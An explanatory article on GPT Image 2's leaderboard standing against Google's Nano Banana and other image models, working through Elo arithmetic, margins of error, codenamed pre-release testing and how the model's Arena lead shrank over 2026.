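# How GPT Image 2 ranked in independent tests and against Google's Nano Banana models

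## GPT Image 2, its rivals and how image models are compared

GPT Image 2 is an image model that OpenAI released on 21 April 2026. It makes pictures from written descriptions (text-to-image generation) and changes pictures that a user supplies (image editing). Developers can use it in their own software through OpenAI's API, where it is called gpt-image-2. In OpenAI's ChatGPT app, the same model powers ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI released a successor on 8 September 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026) and version 2.6 later that autumn, so any ranking of GPT Image 2 should be dated.

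Testers outside OpenAI have mostly compared GPT Image 2 with Google's image models, nicknamed Nano Banana. Its best-known result is a score of 1,512 on Arena, a public voting site formerly called LMArena, on the day of release. The score means little unless the reader knows which rivals it was ranked against and how it was calculated.

### What OpenAI released

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026), OpenAI wanted the model to appeal to professionals and promised accurate charts and scientific diagrams. Such images are useless if their text is garbled, which has long been a problem with image models. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), which closely follows OpenAI's announcement, lists improvements in small text, icons, dense layouts, and text in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. OpenAI conceded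 that the model could still fail on origami instructions and Rubik's Cubes, on details on hidden or reversed surfaces, and on diagrams that need an arrow to point at exactly the right part.

OpenAI advertised resolutions up to 2K, about 2,000 pixels along the longer side, but the API accepts larger images. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, limits gpt-image-2 to a longest edge of 3,840 pixels, an aspect ratio of at most 3:1, and a total of 8,294,400 pixels, which is one 4K frame. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, output above 2K was still in beta at launch and could be inconsistent.

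Editing includes changing one picture (single-image editing) and combining several into a new one (multi-image editing). The guide describes a parameter that controls how strongly a model preserves the details of the pictures a user sends in. OpenAI fixed this parameter at the high level for gpt-image-2, and users cannot change it. This helps with comparisons, because all editing tests of the model run through the API use the same setting.

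Tests of GPT Image 2 can differ in the quality setting they use. The API offers low, medium and high settings, and when the model came out, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image cost $0.006 on low and $0.211 on high. A result listed as "GPT Image 2" may therefore come from a cheap draft or from an image that cost 35 times as much. The default setting, "auto", lets the model choose a level to suit the prompt, so a tester who doesn't change it may get images made at different settings.

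### Thinking mode, and what the API leaves out

Thinking mode is the other large variable. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the basic version of Images 2.0 is available on every ChatGPT plan, while "images with thinking" is available only on paid plans and runs when the user has selected a Thinking or Pro model. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) reported the same split a day later. With thinking on, ChatGPT reasons about the request before drawing. It can also search the web, check its output, and return up to eight images with consistent characters and objects.

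The two modes can give quite different results from the same prompt. OpenAI's safety document, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), describes an experiment with 3,112 prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden images. Before filtering, 22.0% of the images from the basic mode broke the rules. In thinking mode, where OpenAI ran the prompts more than once, the share was 6.7% of 6,944 images. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless one and then draw that. The experiment didn't directly test picture quality, but it does show that a request can change before the image is drawn. The Decoder's reviewer saw a milder difference when comparing the modes on a single prompt, for a horse riding an astronaut. Both modes put the horse on top, as asked, but the basic version looked slightly artificial to the reviewer, while the thinking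 version looked much more like a real photograph.

It was unclear at first whether developers would get thinking mode. *Introducing gpt-image-2* (2026), OpenAI's announcement on its developer forum, lists the mode among the new features with the qualification "with reasoning models". Forum members asked whether this meant anything more than giving a reasoning model an image tool, and one guessed that the phrase referred to ChatGPT. OpenAI's developer guide mostly resolves this. It describes two ways to generate images. With the Image API, a program sends a prompt and gets an image back. With the Responses API, a language model conducts the conversation and calls the image model when it needs a picture. Developers can build something close to thinking mode with the Responses API, but the guide's settings for gpt-image-2 include no thinking switch.

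The API and the ChatGPT app both offer text rendering and editing. The API also has a quality setting and exact pixel sizes, while the app has a ready-made thinking mode. Tests of either product will be published as results for GPT Image 2, even though they measure different systems. A benchmark that sends prompts straight to the Image API measures the image model at some quality setting, without web search or self-checking. A reviewer who uses a paid ChatGPT account with thinking on measures that model together with a reasoning system that plans for it.

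### The rivals

Google's naming is confusing because the highest number is not the highest tier. The first Nano Banana, officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, dates from August 2025. Nano Banana Pro, officially Gemini 3 Pro Image, followed on 20 November 2025 (Android Authority, 2025). Nano Banana 2, officially Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, is a faster and cheaper model that Raisinghani (2026) announced for Google in *Nano Banana 2* on 26 February 2026. She recommended Pro where factual accuracy matters most and Nano Banana 2 for quick work. Both can reason before they draw and can look things up in Google Search, so Google already had such a feature when OpenAI introduced thinking mode. Pro generates up to two intermediate images to plan the composition before the final one, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*.

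OpenAI's previous model, GPT Image 1.5, came out in December 2025. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* repeats a TechCrunch report that OpenAI hurried the launch after its chief executive, Sam Altman, issued a "code red" about catching up with Google.

Three other companies appear repeatedly in the rankings. Microsoft makes the MAI-Image series, in which MAI-Image-2.5 succeeded MAI-Image-2 on 26 May 2026 (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena*, 2026) and version 2.6 followed on 10 August. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, makes Seedream, and Google included its fourth version in the comparisons it published when launching Nano Banana Pro. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok Imagine, which was on Arena by February 2026.

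In the first months of 2026, Google and OpenAI "traded the top spot within a tight margin" on Arena's text-to-image board, while every other company scored below 1,200 points (Arena, 2026). A February snapshot in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) has GPT Image 1.5 first with 1,248 and the 2K version of Nano Banana Pro second with 1,237. Nano Banana 2 then took the lead with 1,280 when it was released. Image-editing scores were even closer. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* gives Arena scores of 1,407 for GPT Image 1.5, 1,401 for Nano Banana 2 and 1,398 for Nano Banana Pro.

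### Four kinds of test

All of these scores come from blind votes, in which a person sees two images for the same request and picks one without knowing which model made which. Arena collects such votes from the public, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists separate boards for text-to-image, single-image editing and multi-image editing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own blind-vote boards.

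Other testers employ trained raters, who judge images against written criteria and can say why an image failed. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule. The scorer is often a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in pictures as well as text. In a reviewer's trial, a journalist or blogger gives a handful of prompts to two or more models and compares the results. The sample is tiny and the reviewer usually knows which model made each image, but readers can look at the pictures for themselves.

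These methods measure different things. NVIDIA's *Arena*, the manual for the chip maker's in-house voting tool, recommends votes for subjective matters where there is no correct answer to score against. How natural a portrait looks is one such matter. A poster's spelling can be checked against a correct answer, and a voter who glances at two attractive posters may well miss a typo.

### From votes to points

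The scores on voting sites are Elo scores, after a rating system from chess. Only the gap between two models carries information. If model A stands *d* points above model B, the formula predicts that A will win this share of the votes between them:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of zero, P is one half. On the day GPT Image 2 came out, Arena (2026) put it 242 points ahead of the runner-up in text-to-image, 125 ahead in single-image editing and 90 ahead in multi-image editing. For the first of these, −242/400 is −0.605, 10 to that power is about 0.248, and 1 divided by 1.248 is 0.80. Voters should prefer GPT Image 2 about four times in five. The same sum for some other gaps:

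| Gap in points | Example | 10^(−d/400) | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 | GPT Image 2's text-to-image lead at launch | 0.248 | 80% |
| 125 | its single-image editing lead | 0.487 | 67% |
| 90 | its multi-image editing lead | 0.596 | 63% |
| 45 | half of that lead | 0.772 | 56% |
| 32 | Nano Banana 2 over GPT Image 1.5, early 2026 | 0.832 | 55% |

A model that trails another by 45 points on a leaderboard still wins 44 of every 100 votes between them. The percentage doesn't show how much better the winning image was, so a model could win 80% of its votes narrowly. It is also a simplification where a site lets voters declare a tie.

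Arena's published ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a hidden strength θ_i and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at 1/(1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i)). The program looks for the strengths that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the recorded votes. Multiplying these strengths by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adding a constant puts them on the familiar Elo scale. The program fits the whole voting history at once, so the order of the votes makes no difference, as TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the manual of a similar site for speech models, explains. In chess, the order of games matters because players' ratings change after each one.

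The gap between two models' scores can therefore be meaningful even if they were never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 64% of the time against B, as should B against C, and the fit predicts that A would win 76% of the time against C. This assumes that one number is enough to describe each model. A model that makes excellent posters and poor portraits gets a middling overall score that doesn't show either.

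### Margins of error, and why two sites do not share a scale

A rating from a finite number of votes is an estimate, so careful leaderboards publish a 95% confidence interval with it. If the whole vote were repeated 100 times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rating about 95 times. In OpenEnvision Lab's February snapshot, GPT Image 1.5 had a rating of 1,248 ± 5 (1,243 to 1,253), and the 2K version of Nano Banana Pro had 1,237 ± 5 (1,232 to 1,242). The ranges don't quite overlap, so OpenAI's model was very probably ahead, though an 11-point gap corresponds to winning only 52% of the votes between the two. The standard version of Nano Banana Pro had 1,233 ± 5, which overlaps heavily with the 2K version's range, so the order of those two was unclear.

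More votes narrow the interval. On the editing board in early 2026, Nano Banana 2 trailed GPT Image 1.5 by six points, but its score rested on around 3,000 votes, against around 50,000 for the OpenAI model, and Arena marked it as preliminary. If 3,000 independent votes split evenly, chance alone can move the result by about 1.8 percentage points either way. Near an even split, one Elo point is worth about 0.14 of a percentage point, so the margin is about 12 Elo points, twice the gap between the two models. The interval covers only random variation in the votes. More votes will not correct for voters with odd tastes or for a lack of requests for the kind of image a particular user needs.

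Scores from different sites can't be compared directly, however many votes each site collects. The rating formula uses only the differences between scores, so each site can choose its own baseline. TTS Arena, for example, centres its ratings on 1,500. The sites also rank different sets of models and give voters different tasks. Arena's visitors write their own prompts. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, Artificial Analysis supplied the prompts when it set up its image board and asked the public which image reflected the prompt better.

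In early 2026, GPT Image 1.5 scored 1,248 points on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard and, at its high setting, 1,268 on Artificial Analysis's. The 20-point difference is meaningless because scores can't be compared across leaderboards, but the gaps between models can. GPT Image 1.5 trailed Nano Banana 2 by 32 points on Arena and led it by four on Artificial Analysis. The two groups of voters therefore disagreed, though only slightly, since a four-point lead comes to 50.6% of the votes.

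## Arena's blind votes at launch

GPT Image 2 ranked first on all three of Arena's image leaderboards on 21 April 2026, the day OpenAI released it. Its lead in text-to-image was the largest Arena had recorded. Some figures that circulated afterwards were mislabelled. Before the launch, OpenAI had tested image models on the site under false names, a practice that critics of Arena say favours large companies.

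### How an image vote works

A visitor to Arena selects the image tool, types a prompt and gets two pictures from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better one, and the site then reveals which model made each picture, according to Arena's *How It Works*. For the editing boards, the visitor also supplies one or more pictures to change. Arena (2026) states in its user guide that votes from these anonymous battles count toward the text-to-image rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare side by side, but Arena leaves those votes out of the rankings.

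Voters therefore judge images made from their own prompts, and they know what they wanted better than a stranger would.

Arena chooses which two models compete in each battle, and its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), require at least one of them to be publicly available. Arena may show new and leading models more often, and it reweights the votes to keep the extra appearances from distorting the scores. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on a leaderboard.

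Arena excludes some votes, using filters that catch careless and dishonest voting. According to its changelog, it began in September 2025 to drop votes from people whose voting looked statistically abnormal. In January 2026 it began removing duplicate votes in text-to-image and became more consistent about discarding battles in which a model's identity had leaked. A month later it added a filter for vague or noisy text-to-image prompts.

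### The tape models

In early April 2026, three unfamiliar image models appeared in Arena's battles: maskingtape-alpha, gaffertape-alpha and packingtape-alpha. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under labels that hide who made them. Users shared the pictures online and concluded that the models were OpenAI's. Dominguez (2026), in *OpenAI’s Next Image Model Just Leaked. The Examples Are Insane*, wrote on 5 April that all three had vanished within hours of people identifying them. He was certain they were GPT Image 2, and he described portraits that several people could not recognise as AI-made.

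News outlets reported more cautiously on 6 April that OpenAI appeared to be testing an "Image V2" under the three names, according to *GPT Image 2* (2026), a guide on an image-generation site that still listed the story as a rumour. OpenAI engineers confirmed on the launch livestream that the model had been on testing sites under those names, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop ‘Renaissance’*.

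TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026) traces GPT Image 2 further back, to anonymous entries called Chestnut and Hazelnut in December 2025. This is doubtful because OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 that same month, and the entries may well have been early versions of it.

It is also unclear how the three tape models differed, or which of them, if any, became the model OpenAI released. When a company releases a model it has tested under a codename, Arena adds that model's score to the public board under its official name, provided the model meets Arena's rules. Some of the votes that put GPT Image 2 in first place may therefore have been votes on images by "maskingtape-alpha" or another of the tape models.

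### The scores on the three boards

Arena (2026) announced the results on launch day. The runners-up below are the ones Arena named, and their scores are calculated from the gaps it reported.

| Board | GPT Image 2 | Runner-up named by Arena | Runner-up's score | Gap | Expected share of votes for GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 1,512 | Nano Banana 2, with web search | 1,270 | 242 | 80% |
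| Single-image editing | 1,513 | Nano Banana Pro | 1,388 | 125 | 67% |
| Multi-image editing | 1,464 | Nano Banana 2 | 1,374 | 90 | 63% |

The last column is calculated with the Elo formula. GPT Image 2's lead was much smaller in editing, and Nano Banana 2 should still win more than a third of the votes on tasks that combine several pictures.

GPT Image 2's text-to-image lead was far larger than usual. When GPT Image 1.5 arrived in December 2025, it entered LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) with 1,264 points, 29 more than Google's best model, which corresponds to 54% of the votes between them. Arena (2026) listed other models that ranked below GPT Image 2, including Microsoft's MAI-Image-2, xAI's Grok Imagine and Reve V1.5, from the smaller developer Reve.

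OpenAI improved less in editing. GPT Image 1.5 had scored 1,407 on the single-image editing board early in the year, so the new model was roughly 100 points better there, compared with about 270 in text-to-image. The editing comparison is rough because the two scores come from different months, and ratings drift as new models and votes arrive. Even so, much of the difference between the boards seems to come from OpenAI's model improving far more at generating images than at editing them.

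Arena's changelog lists the model as "gpt-image-2 (medium)". Voters were judging the middle quality setting, so the launch scores are weak evidence of how the high setting performs. The listing mentions no thinking mode or web search, while Nano Banana 2 had web search in the text-to-image comparison. OpenAI's text-to-image lead therefore doesn't seem to come from extra tools or the model's most expensive setting.

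Arena's launch scores imply that GPT Image 2 would win 80% of direct matchups with Nano Banana 2. Model Perspective, in *GPT-Image-2 Shows Near-Perfect Chinese Text Rendering and Dominates Arena.ai Rankings*, gives win rates of 93% for GPT Image 2 and 67% for Nano Banana 2, but those figures make sense only as averages over all the opponents each model met, including many old and weak ones. Arena ranked 54 text-to-image models that April, and some scored more than 300 points below the leaders.

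### Gains over the old model, or leads over the rivals?

Arena also ranks text-to-image models in seven categories of prompt, and GPT Image 2 came first in all of them. The category figures widely repeated after the launch range from +197 for art to +316 for text rendering. Some accounts describe these as gains over GPT Image 1.5, while others, including BestHub's *GPT-Image-2 Dominates Image Generation*, present them as leads, alongside GPT Image 2's 242-point lead over the second-placed model.

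The arithmetic supports the first reading. Nano Banana 2 was second overall, 242 points behind GPT Image 2. In any single category, the runner-up is either Nano Banana 2 or a model that beat it there, so GPT Image 2's leads over the runners-up should average about 242 points or somewhat less. The six figures that BestHub lists for named categories average 268, and five of them are above 242. Model Perspective puts GPT Image 2's overall gain over GPT Image 1.5 at 271 points, which is very close to that average. Arena's overall score isn't a simple average of the categories, because some kinds of prompt are more common than others, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

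Read as gains over GPT Image 1.5, the figures give these expected results between OpenAI's new model and its old one:

| Category | Gain over GPT Image 1.5 | Expected share of votes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 316 | 86% |
| Portraits | 296 | 85% |
| Product and brand design | 277 | 83% |
| 3D modelling | 274 | 83% |
| Photorealistic and film-like images | 247 | 81% |
| Art | 197 | 76% |

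GPT Image 2's leads over Google's best models were smaller than its gains over OpenAI's previous best, because Google had been ahead. On 9 April, twelve days before the launch, Google's best model scored 1,292 on Arena's text-rendering board, and OpenAI's best, presumably GPT Image 1.5, scored 1,256 (Arena, 2026). If those scores barely moved before the launch, GPT Image 2's gain of 316 points over the OpenAI model put it about 280 points ahead of the Google one, which corresponds to 83% of the votes. On the photorealism board, Google led by 1,266 to 1,245 on the same date (Arena, 2026). On the same assumption, GPT Image 2's gain of 247 points there put it about 226 points ahead of Google's model, or 79% of the votes.

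So text was probably where GPT Image 2 had improved most, and its lead over Google was probably larger there than overall. This fits what OpenAI advertised. The votes don't prove that the text in the pictures was correct, since voters can miss typos. The figures cover only text-to-image generation. Arena did not divide its editing boards into the same seven categories until 30 July.

### Who came second in single-image editing?

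Arena's announcement lists Nano Banana Pro second in single-image editing, but one copy of the table lists an older OpenAI model second.

The copy is probably right about the order. According to *GPT Image 2*, OpenAI's chatgpt-image-latest-high-fidelity led that board earlier in April, while GPT Image 1.5 was listed separately in fifth place. "Chatgpt-image-latest" is OpenAI's label for whichever image model ChatGPT currently uses. When GPT Image 2 took first place, the former leader should have dropped to second, which would leave Nano Banana Pro third at best. Arena's changelog also helps explain why the confusion arose over editing. In December 2025, Arena added the ChatGPT entry only to its editing board, but added GPT Image 1.5 to both the editing and text-to-image boards.

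Arena may have skipped OpenAI's own older model to name the nearest competitor. If so, GPT Image 2 led Google's best editing model by 125 points and the actual second-place model by less. Arena's figure is still the right one for comparing OpenAI with Google.

### How many votes were there?

The text of Arena's launch posts and its changelog don't give the number of votes behind the scores. Arena's rules require at least 1,000. The previous launch suggests the number was higher, since GPT Image 1.5 had 8,871 votes on the day Arena listed it, with a margin of error of ±7 points. Some of those votes were probably cast before the release.

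Even the minimum would be enough to establish the lead. Suppose that GPT Image 2 had only 1,000 votes, all of them against Nano Banana 2, and won 80%. The standard error of that percentage is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

which gives a 95% margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. At this part of the Elo curve, one percentage point is worth about 11 Elo points, so the margin is about 27. In reality the votes are spread over many opponents, which changes the sum somewhat, but chance alone can't produce a lead of 242 points, or even the 90 points in multi-image editing. The missing count matters more for the exact scores. With so few votes, 1,512 could as easily have been 1,490 or 1,530.

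Early votes can also differ from later ones in ways that a margin of error doesn't capture. The first people to try a new model may be enthusiasts, or may ask for the things it is supposed to be good at. In a snapshot by OpenEnvision Lab, for example, GPT Image 1.5's score had slipped from 1,264 to 1,248 by February 2026, on 41,719 votes. Google's two leading entries hardly moved in that time, and OpenAI's lead fell from 29 points to 11. Arena had also changed its filters, so early voters may not fully explain the drop.

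Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, and it removes the mark once enough people have voted after the release. Arena didn't mention the label in its launch posts about GPT Image 2, though the score would seem to qualify if it included votes for a tape model. A drop like GPT Image 1.5's would still have left GPT Image 2 more than 220 points ahead. Arena revised the score on 5 May, when it had votes from its full user base.

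### Does secret testing favour large laboratories?

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 critique of Arena's chatbot leaderboard by Singh and colleagues, raised a more serious objection to the anonymous tests, arguing that a company can privately test many versions of a model and release only the one that scores best. Large laboratories benefit most because they have the most versions to test.

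Part of the advantage is pure luck. Suppose a company submits several versions that are equally good. Their scores will still differ a little, because each rests on a limited number of votes, and the highest will usually be an overestimate. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of σ points, the best of *N* versions will on average come out too high by

c_N × σ

where c_N is about 0.85 for three versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. More versions increase the error slowly, and more votes reduce it, because σ shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

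Arena disputed the critics' suggestion that private testing could add more than 100 points. It replied that this figure came from a simulation that used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real boost was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a similar boost. On Arena's photorealism board, a model with 3,188 votes had a margin of ±10, which means a σ of about 5. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 11 or 12 points. Arena added that the boost fades as new people vote on the released model, since the model's developer can't select those votes.

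The simulated 100 points would require versions that really differ in quality. Arena replies that testing is meant to find the best version, and that a company that releases that version has released a better model. This is a fair reply to the charge of cheating as long as the released model is the one that earned the score, but it doesn't address unequal resources.

Arena said that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. It said it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But Arena also acknowledged that larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more. The richest companies therefore still get the most chances, even though every developer has the same permission. Arena promised to disclose that companies could test several versions at once, and the rules in force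 in April 2026 include that disclosure.

Picking the luckiest of several test versions would raise GPT Image 2's score, but only slightly. OpenAI tested at least three versions, if the three tape models were different. With only 1,000 votes each, σ would be about 14 points by the calculation in the previous part, and picking the luckiest of three would add about 12 points. Even if OpenAI had secretly tested fifty, the boost would be only about 31 points, while the smallest of the three launch leads was 90. Google could test its own models the same way, so some of the advantage may cancel out.

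The possibility that OpenAI learned from the tests is harder to rule out. In March 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, published a policy promising developers their private results and a sample of up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). The 2026 rules still provide for sharing conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help developers improve them. OpenAI could in principle have used such data to adjust GPT Image 2 to the tastes of Arena's visitors, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Later Arena votes would not reveal such an adjustment, because the new voters would probably share those tastes. A separate group of judges, or a test with correct answers, would be more likely to reveal it.

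## How the Arena lead changed after launch

GPT Image 2 soon lost most of the lead it had on launch day. Arena revised the model's scores on 5 May 2026, and by early June GPT Image 2 was 104 points ahead of second place in text-to-image, down from 242. Microsoft cut the gap to 45 points in August, and OpenAI's own newer models passed GPT Image 2 in September. GPT Image 2's text-to-image rating has hardly moved since the revision, going from 1,384 in June to 1,382 in November.

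| Board | Date (2026) | GPT Image 2 | Place | Best model from another company | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 21 April | 1,512 | 1st | Nano Banana 2, 1,270 | 242 |
| | before 5 May | 1,507 | 1st | Nano Banana 2, score unknown | – |
| | 3 June | 1,384 | 1st | Reve 2.0, 1,280 | 104 |
| | 10 August | 1,381 | 1st | MAI-Image-2.6, 1,336 | 45 |
| | October | 1,381 | 3rd | MAI-Image-2.6, 1,329 | 52 |
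| | early November | 1,382 | 5th | MAI-Image-2.6, 1,330 | 52 |
| Single-image editing | 21 April | 1,513 | 1st | Nano Banana Pro, 1,388 | 125 |
| | 12 May | 1,467 | 1st | a Google model, 1,387 | 80 |
| | 22 May | 1,467 | 1st | an xAI model, 1,388 | 79 |
| | 12 August | 1,463 | 1st | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (low), 1,439 | 24 |
| Multi-image editing | 21 April | 1,464 | 1st | Nano Banana 2, 1,374 | 90 |
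| | 16 November | 1,455 | 4th | MAI-Image-2.7, 1,458 | −3 |

The October and early November dates are approximate. Arena's October listing includes what appears to be Nano Banana 2.1, which joined the site on 6 October. Its November listing adds two OpenAI models with few votes, evidently GPT Image 2.6, which was not yet in Arena's changelog on 26 October.

Arena scores from different months are comparable because the scale hardly shifted. The one model from Stability AI, an older image-model company, scored 938 in both June and November. Google's best text-to-image score was 1,270 on launch day and 1,269 on 3 June. GPT Image 2's score fell by 128 points over the same six weeks, while the scores of the models around it barely changed.

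### The revision of 5 May

Arena explained the new figure in its changelog: "The updated score reflects performance across Arena's full user base." The launch score must therefore have come from only some of those users. Arena didn't say which ones, or how many votes they had cast.

The last known score before the revision is 1,507, from Pixazo, a company that sells access to many image models and copies Arena's ratings onto its own site. The figure is undated but fits only the two weeks after launch. The first dated score after the revision is from 3 June, when GPT Image 2 scored 1,384 ± 6 on 44,141 votes. Its score for single-image editing fell less and was 1,467 on 12 May, 46 points below its launch score (Arena, 2026). An older OpenAI model was second in editing with 1,393, ahead of Google's best at 1,387, and had probably been second at launch too.

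The 128-point fall is too large for chance, or the luck of picking the best of three test versions, to explain. Even with only 1,000 votes, chance would account for about 27 points and picking the best version for about 12.

A different pool of voters can change a rating in two ways. First, new voters bring different prompts. If early voters mostly asked for posters full of text, where GPT Image 2 was strongest, and later voters asked for paintings, its score would drop even if everyone had the same taste.

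The lead must also have shrunk within at least some categories. At launch, GPT Image 2's lead over GPT Image 1.5 ranged from 197 points in art to 316 in text rendering. By 3 June, its overall lead over what is evidently the same older model was 142 points (1,384 against 1,242). An average of the launch leads can't fall below the smallest, 197, whatever the mix of prompts.

The second way is through the voters' preferences. Suppose that early voters chose GPT Image 2 over Nano Banana 2 in 80% of battles, as the launch scores imply. The June scores imply about 66%. If the early voters supplied a tenth of all the votes by then, the others must have chosen GPT Image 2 about 64% of the time:

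0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 64.4% ≈ 66%

Arena's wider public still preferred GPT Image 2, but by about two votes to one, down from four to one. The early voters may have been enthusiasts. Some may also have recognised the new model's pictures after the hunt for the tape models, which would mean their votes weren't blind. Some early votes may have been for a tape model that differed from the released one. Arena has published nothing that would distinguish between these explanations.

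The early votes seem to have lost their influence quickly. If they had still been raising the editing score in mid-May, it should have kept falling as new votes diluted them. But the score was still 1,467 on 22 May, after the number of votes had grown from 50,169 to 62,211 (Arena, 2026). The text-to-image score moved by two points between June and November, while the number of votes more than doubled. About 1,382 is therefore a much better estimate of what Arena's users think of the model than the well-known 1,512.

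It is unclear why GPT Image 2's scores fell unevenly across the three boards. Its text-to-image score fell 128 points by June and its single-image editing score fell 46 by mid-May, but in November its multi-image score was only nine points below its launch level. If early voters had simply liked the look of OpenAI's pictures, all three scores should have fallen by similar amounts.

### Stronger rivals

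By 10 August, GPT Image 2's lead in text-to-image had fallen by 197 points. About two-thirds of that came from a 131-point drop in its own score, nearly all of it by early June. The rest came from the second-place score, which was 66 points higher than in April. In single-image editing, its lead over the best model from another company fell by 101 points, because its own score fell by 50 and the best score from another company rose by 51.

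Microsoft became the new runner-up in text-to-image. Its MAI-Image-2, which joined Arena in March, had 1,183 points in June. MAI-Image-2.5 entered in third place on 26 May and had 1,254 points on 3 June, 130 behind GPT Image 2. On 10 August, Arena announced that MAI-Image-2.6 had reached second place with 1,336 points, 45 behind GPT Image 2. A 45-point gap corresponds to GPT Image 2 winning 56% of the votes between the two. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), the model scored 79 points higher than its predecessor overall and 91 points higher in text rendering.

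Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 had already reached second place in single-image editing at the start of June (Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*). By August, the runner-up there was Grok Imagine Image 2.0, from xAI, which Arena now lists as SpaceXAI. The model joined the text-to-image and editing boards on 7 August. *GPT Image 2*, a web guide last checked on 12 August, lists GPT Image 2 at 1,463 points in editing and second place at 1,439. Arena's posts identify the runner-up as Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (low). MAI-Image-2.6 entered that board in third place a few days later, with 1,420.

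The 24-point editing lead corresponds to winning about 53% of head-to-head votes. It was also less certain than the text-to-image lead, because Arena still marked the Grok score as preliminary, and preliminary scores can fall a long way, as GPT Image 2's did. In text-to-image, the same Grok model was third with 1,316 points, 65 behind OpenAI's model.

Google's models did almost nothing to narrow GPT Image 2's lead before the autumn. In a listing from the weeks after MAI-Image-2.6 arrived, Arena had GPT Image 2 at 1,382 and Google's best model at 1,263. That 119-point lead was slightly larger than the 115 points of early June, and with either lead GPT Image 2 would be expected to win about two in three votes against Google's model. The gap narrowed noticeably only in October, when Nano Banana 2.1 joined with a score of about 1,325. This reduced GPT Image 2's lead to 56 points, or an expected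 58% of the votes.

### Changes in which votes count

Arena also changed its rules twice after the launch, but neither change had a visible effect on GPT Image 2's score.

The first change came on 12 May, when Arena began counting votes from battles held in direct chats, where a user normally talks to a single model. Since March, it had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. It planned to add the older votes, from March to May, over the following month and warned that scores might "shift slightly" as a result.

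It isn't clear whether this affected the image boards. Arena announced the change for its leaderboards in general, but the details it gave mostly concern text. The new prompts were longer and leaned towards coding and following instructions. Arena also found two biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company's models. Arena corrected for both on the text, vision, search and document boards, but did not mention the image boards.

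Image votes from direct chats made little difference to the scores, if they counted at all. GPT Image 2 had the same editing score on 12 and 22 May, and the scores of the older OpenAI model and Google's three leading models changed by at most one point. The older votes were still being added then, but the text-to-image score changed by only two or three points between 3 June and August.

The second change certainly affected the image boards. On 26 October, all three began to count image battles from Arena's Agent Mode, in which a model works through a task in several steps. The lead had narrowed to 45 points more than two months earlier, so this change can't have caused the narrowing. It didn't noticeably change GPT Image 2's text-to-image score either, which was 1,381 in August and 1,382 in early November.

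Arena also seems to have removed some votes in the autumn. GPT Image 1.5's text-to-image votes fell from 174,012 in October to 169,318 in early November, and many other older models lost a few per cent of theirs. The changelog up to 26 October doesn't explain this. GPT Image 1.5's score stayed at 1,236, so the missing votes can't have been very different from the rest.

### OpenAI's own successors

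GPT Image 2 lost first place to another OpenAI model. On 8 September, OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 to developers in two versions, Flare and Sunburst. OpenAI says Flare, the default, makes better images than GPT Image 2 in half the time. Sunburst is slower and gives tighter control over edits. Arena added both to its three image leaderboards the same day.

A day later they were first and second in text-to-image and single-image editing, with GPT Image 2 third in both, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5*. The two new models' scores were preliminary, based on roughly 3,000 text-to-image votes each, against 78,731 for GPT Image 2. Arena couldn't yet tell which new model was better.

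This time the early order held. In October, with around 40,000 votes each, Sunburst had 1,427 ± 5 points and Flare 1,401 ± 5. GPT Image 2 had 1,381 ± 4, so none of the three ranges overlapped. But the improvements were modest. Sunburst's 46-point lead over GPT Image 2 corresponds to 57% of head-to-head votes, and Flare's 20-point lead to 53%. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* also ranks both above GPT Image 2.

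OpenAI's advance was larger in multi-image editing, where Arena (2026) scored Sunburst 72 points above GPT Image 2 on 16 November, equivalent to winning 60% of the votes between them. This fits OpenAI's description of the new models, in which the company stresses changing only what the user asks for and keeping the subjects of reference photos recognisable. GPT Image 2's largest gains, by contrast, had been in making new images.

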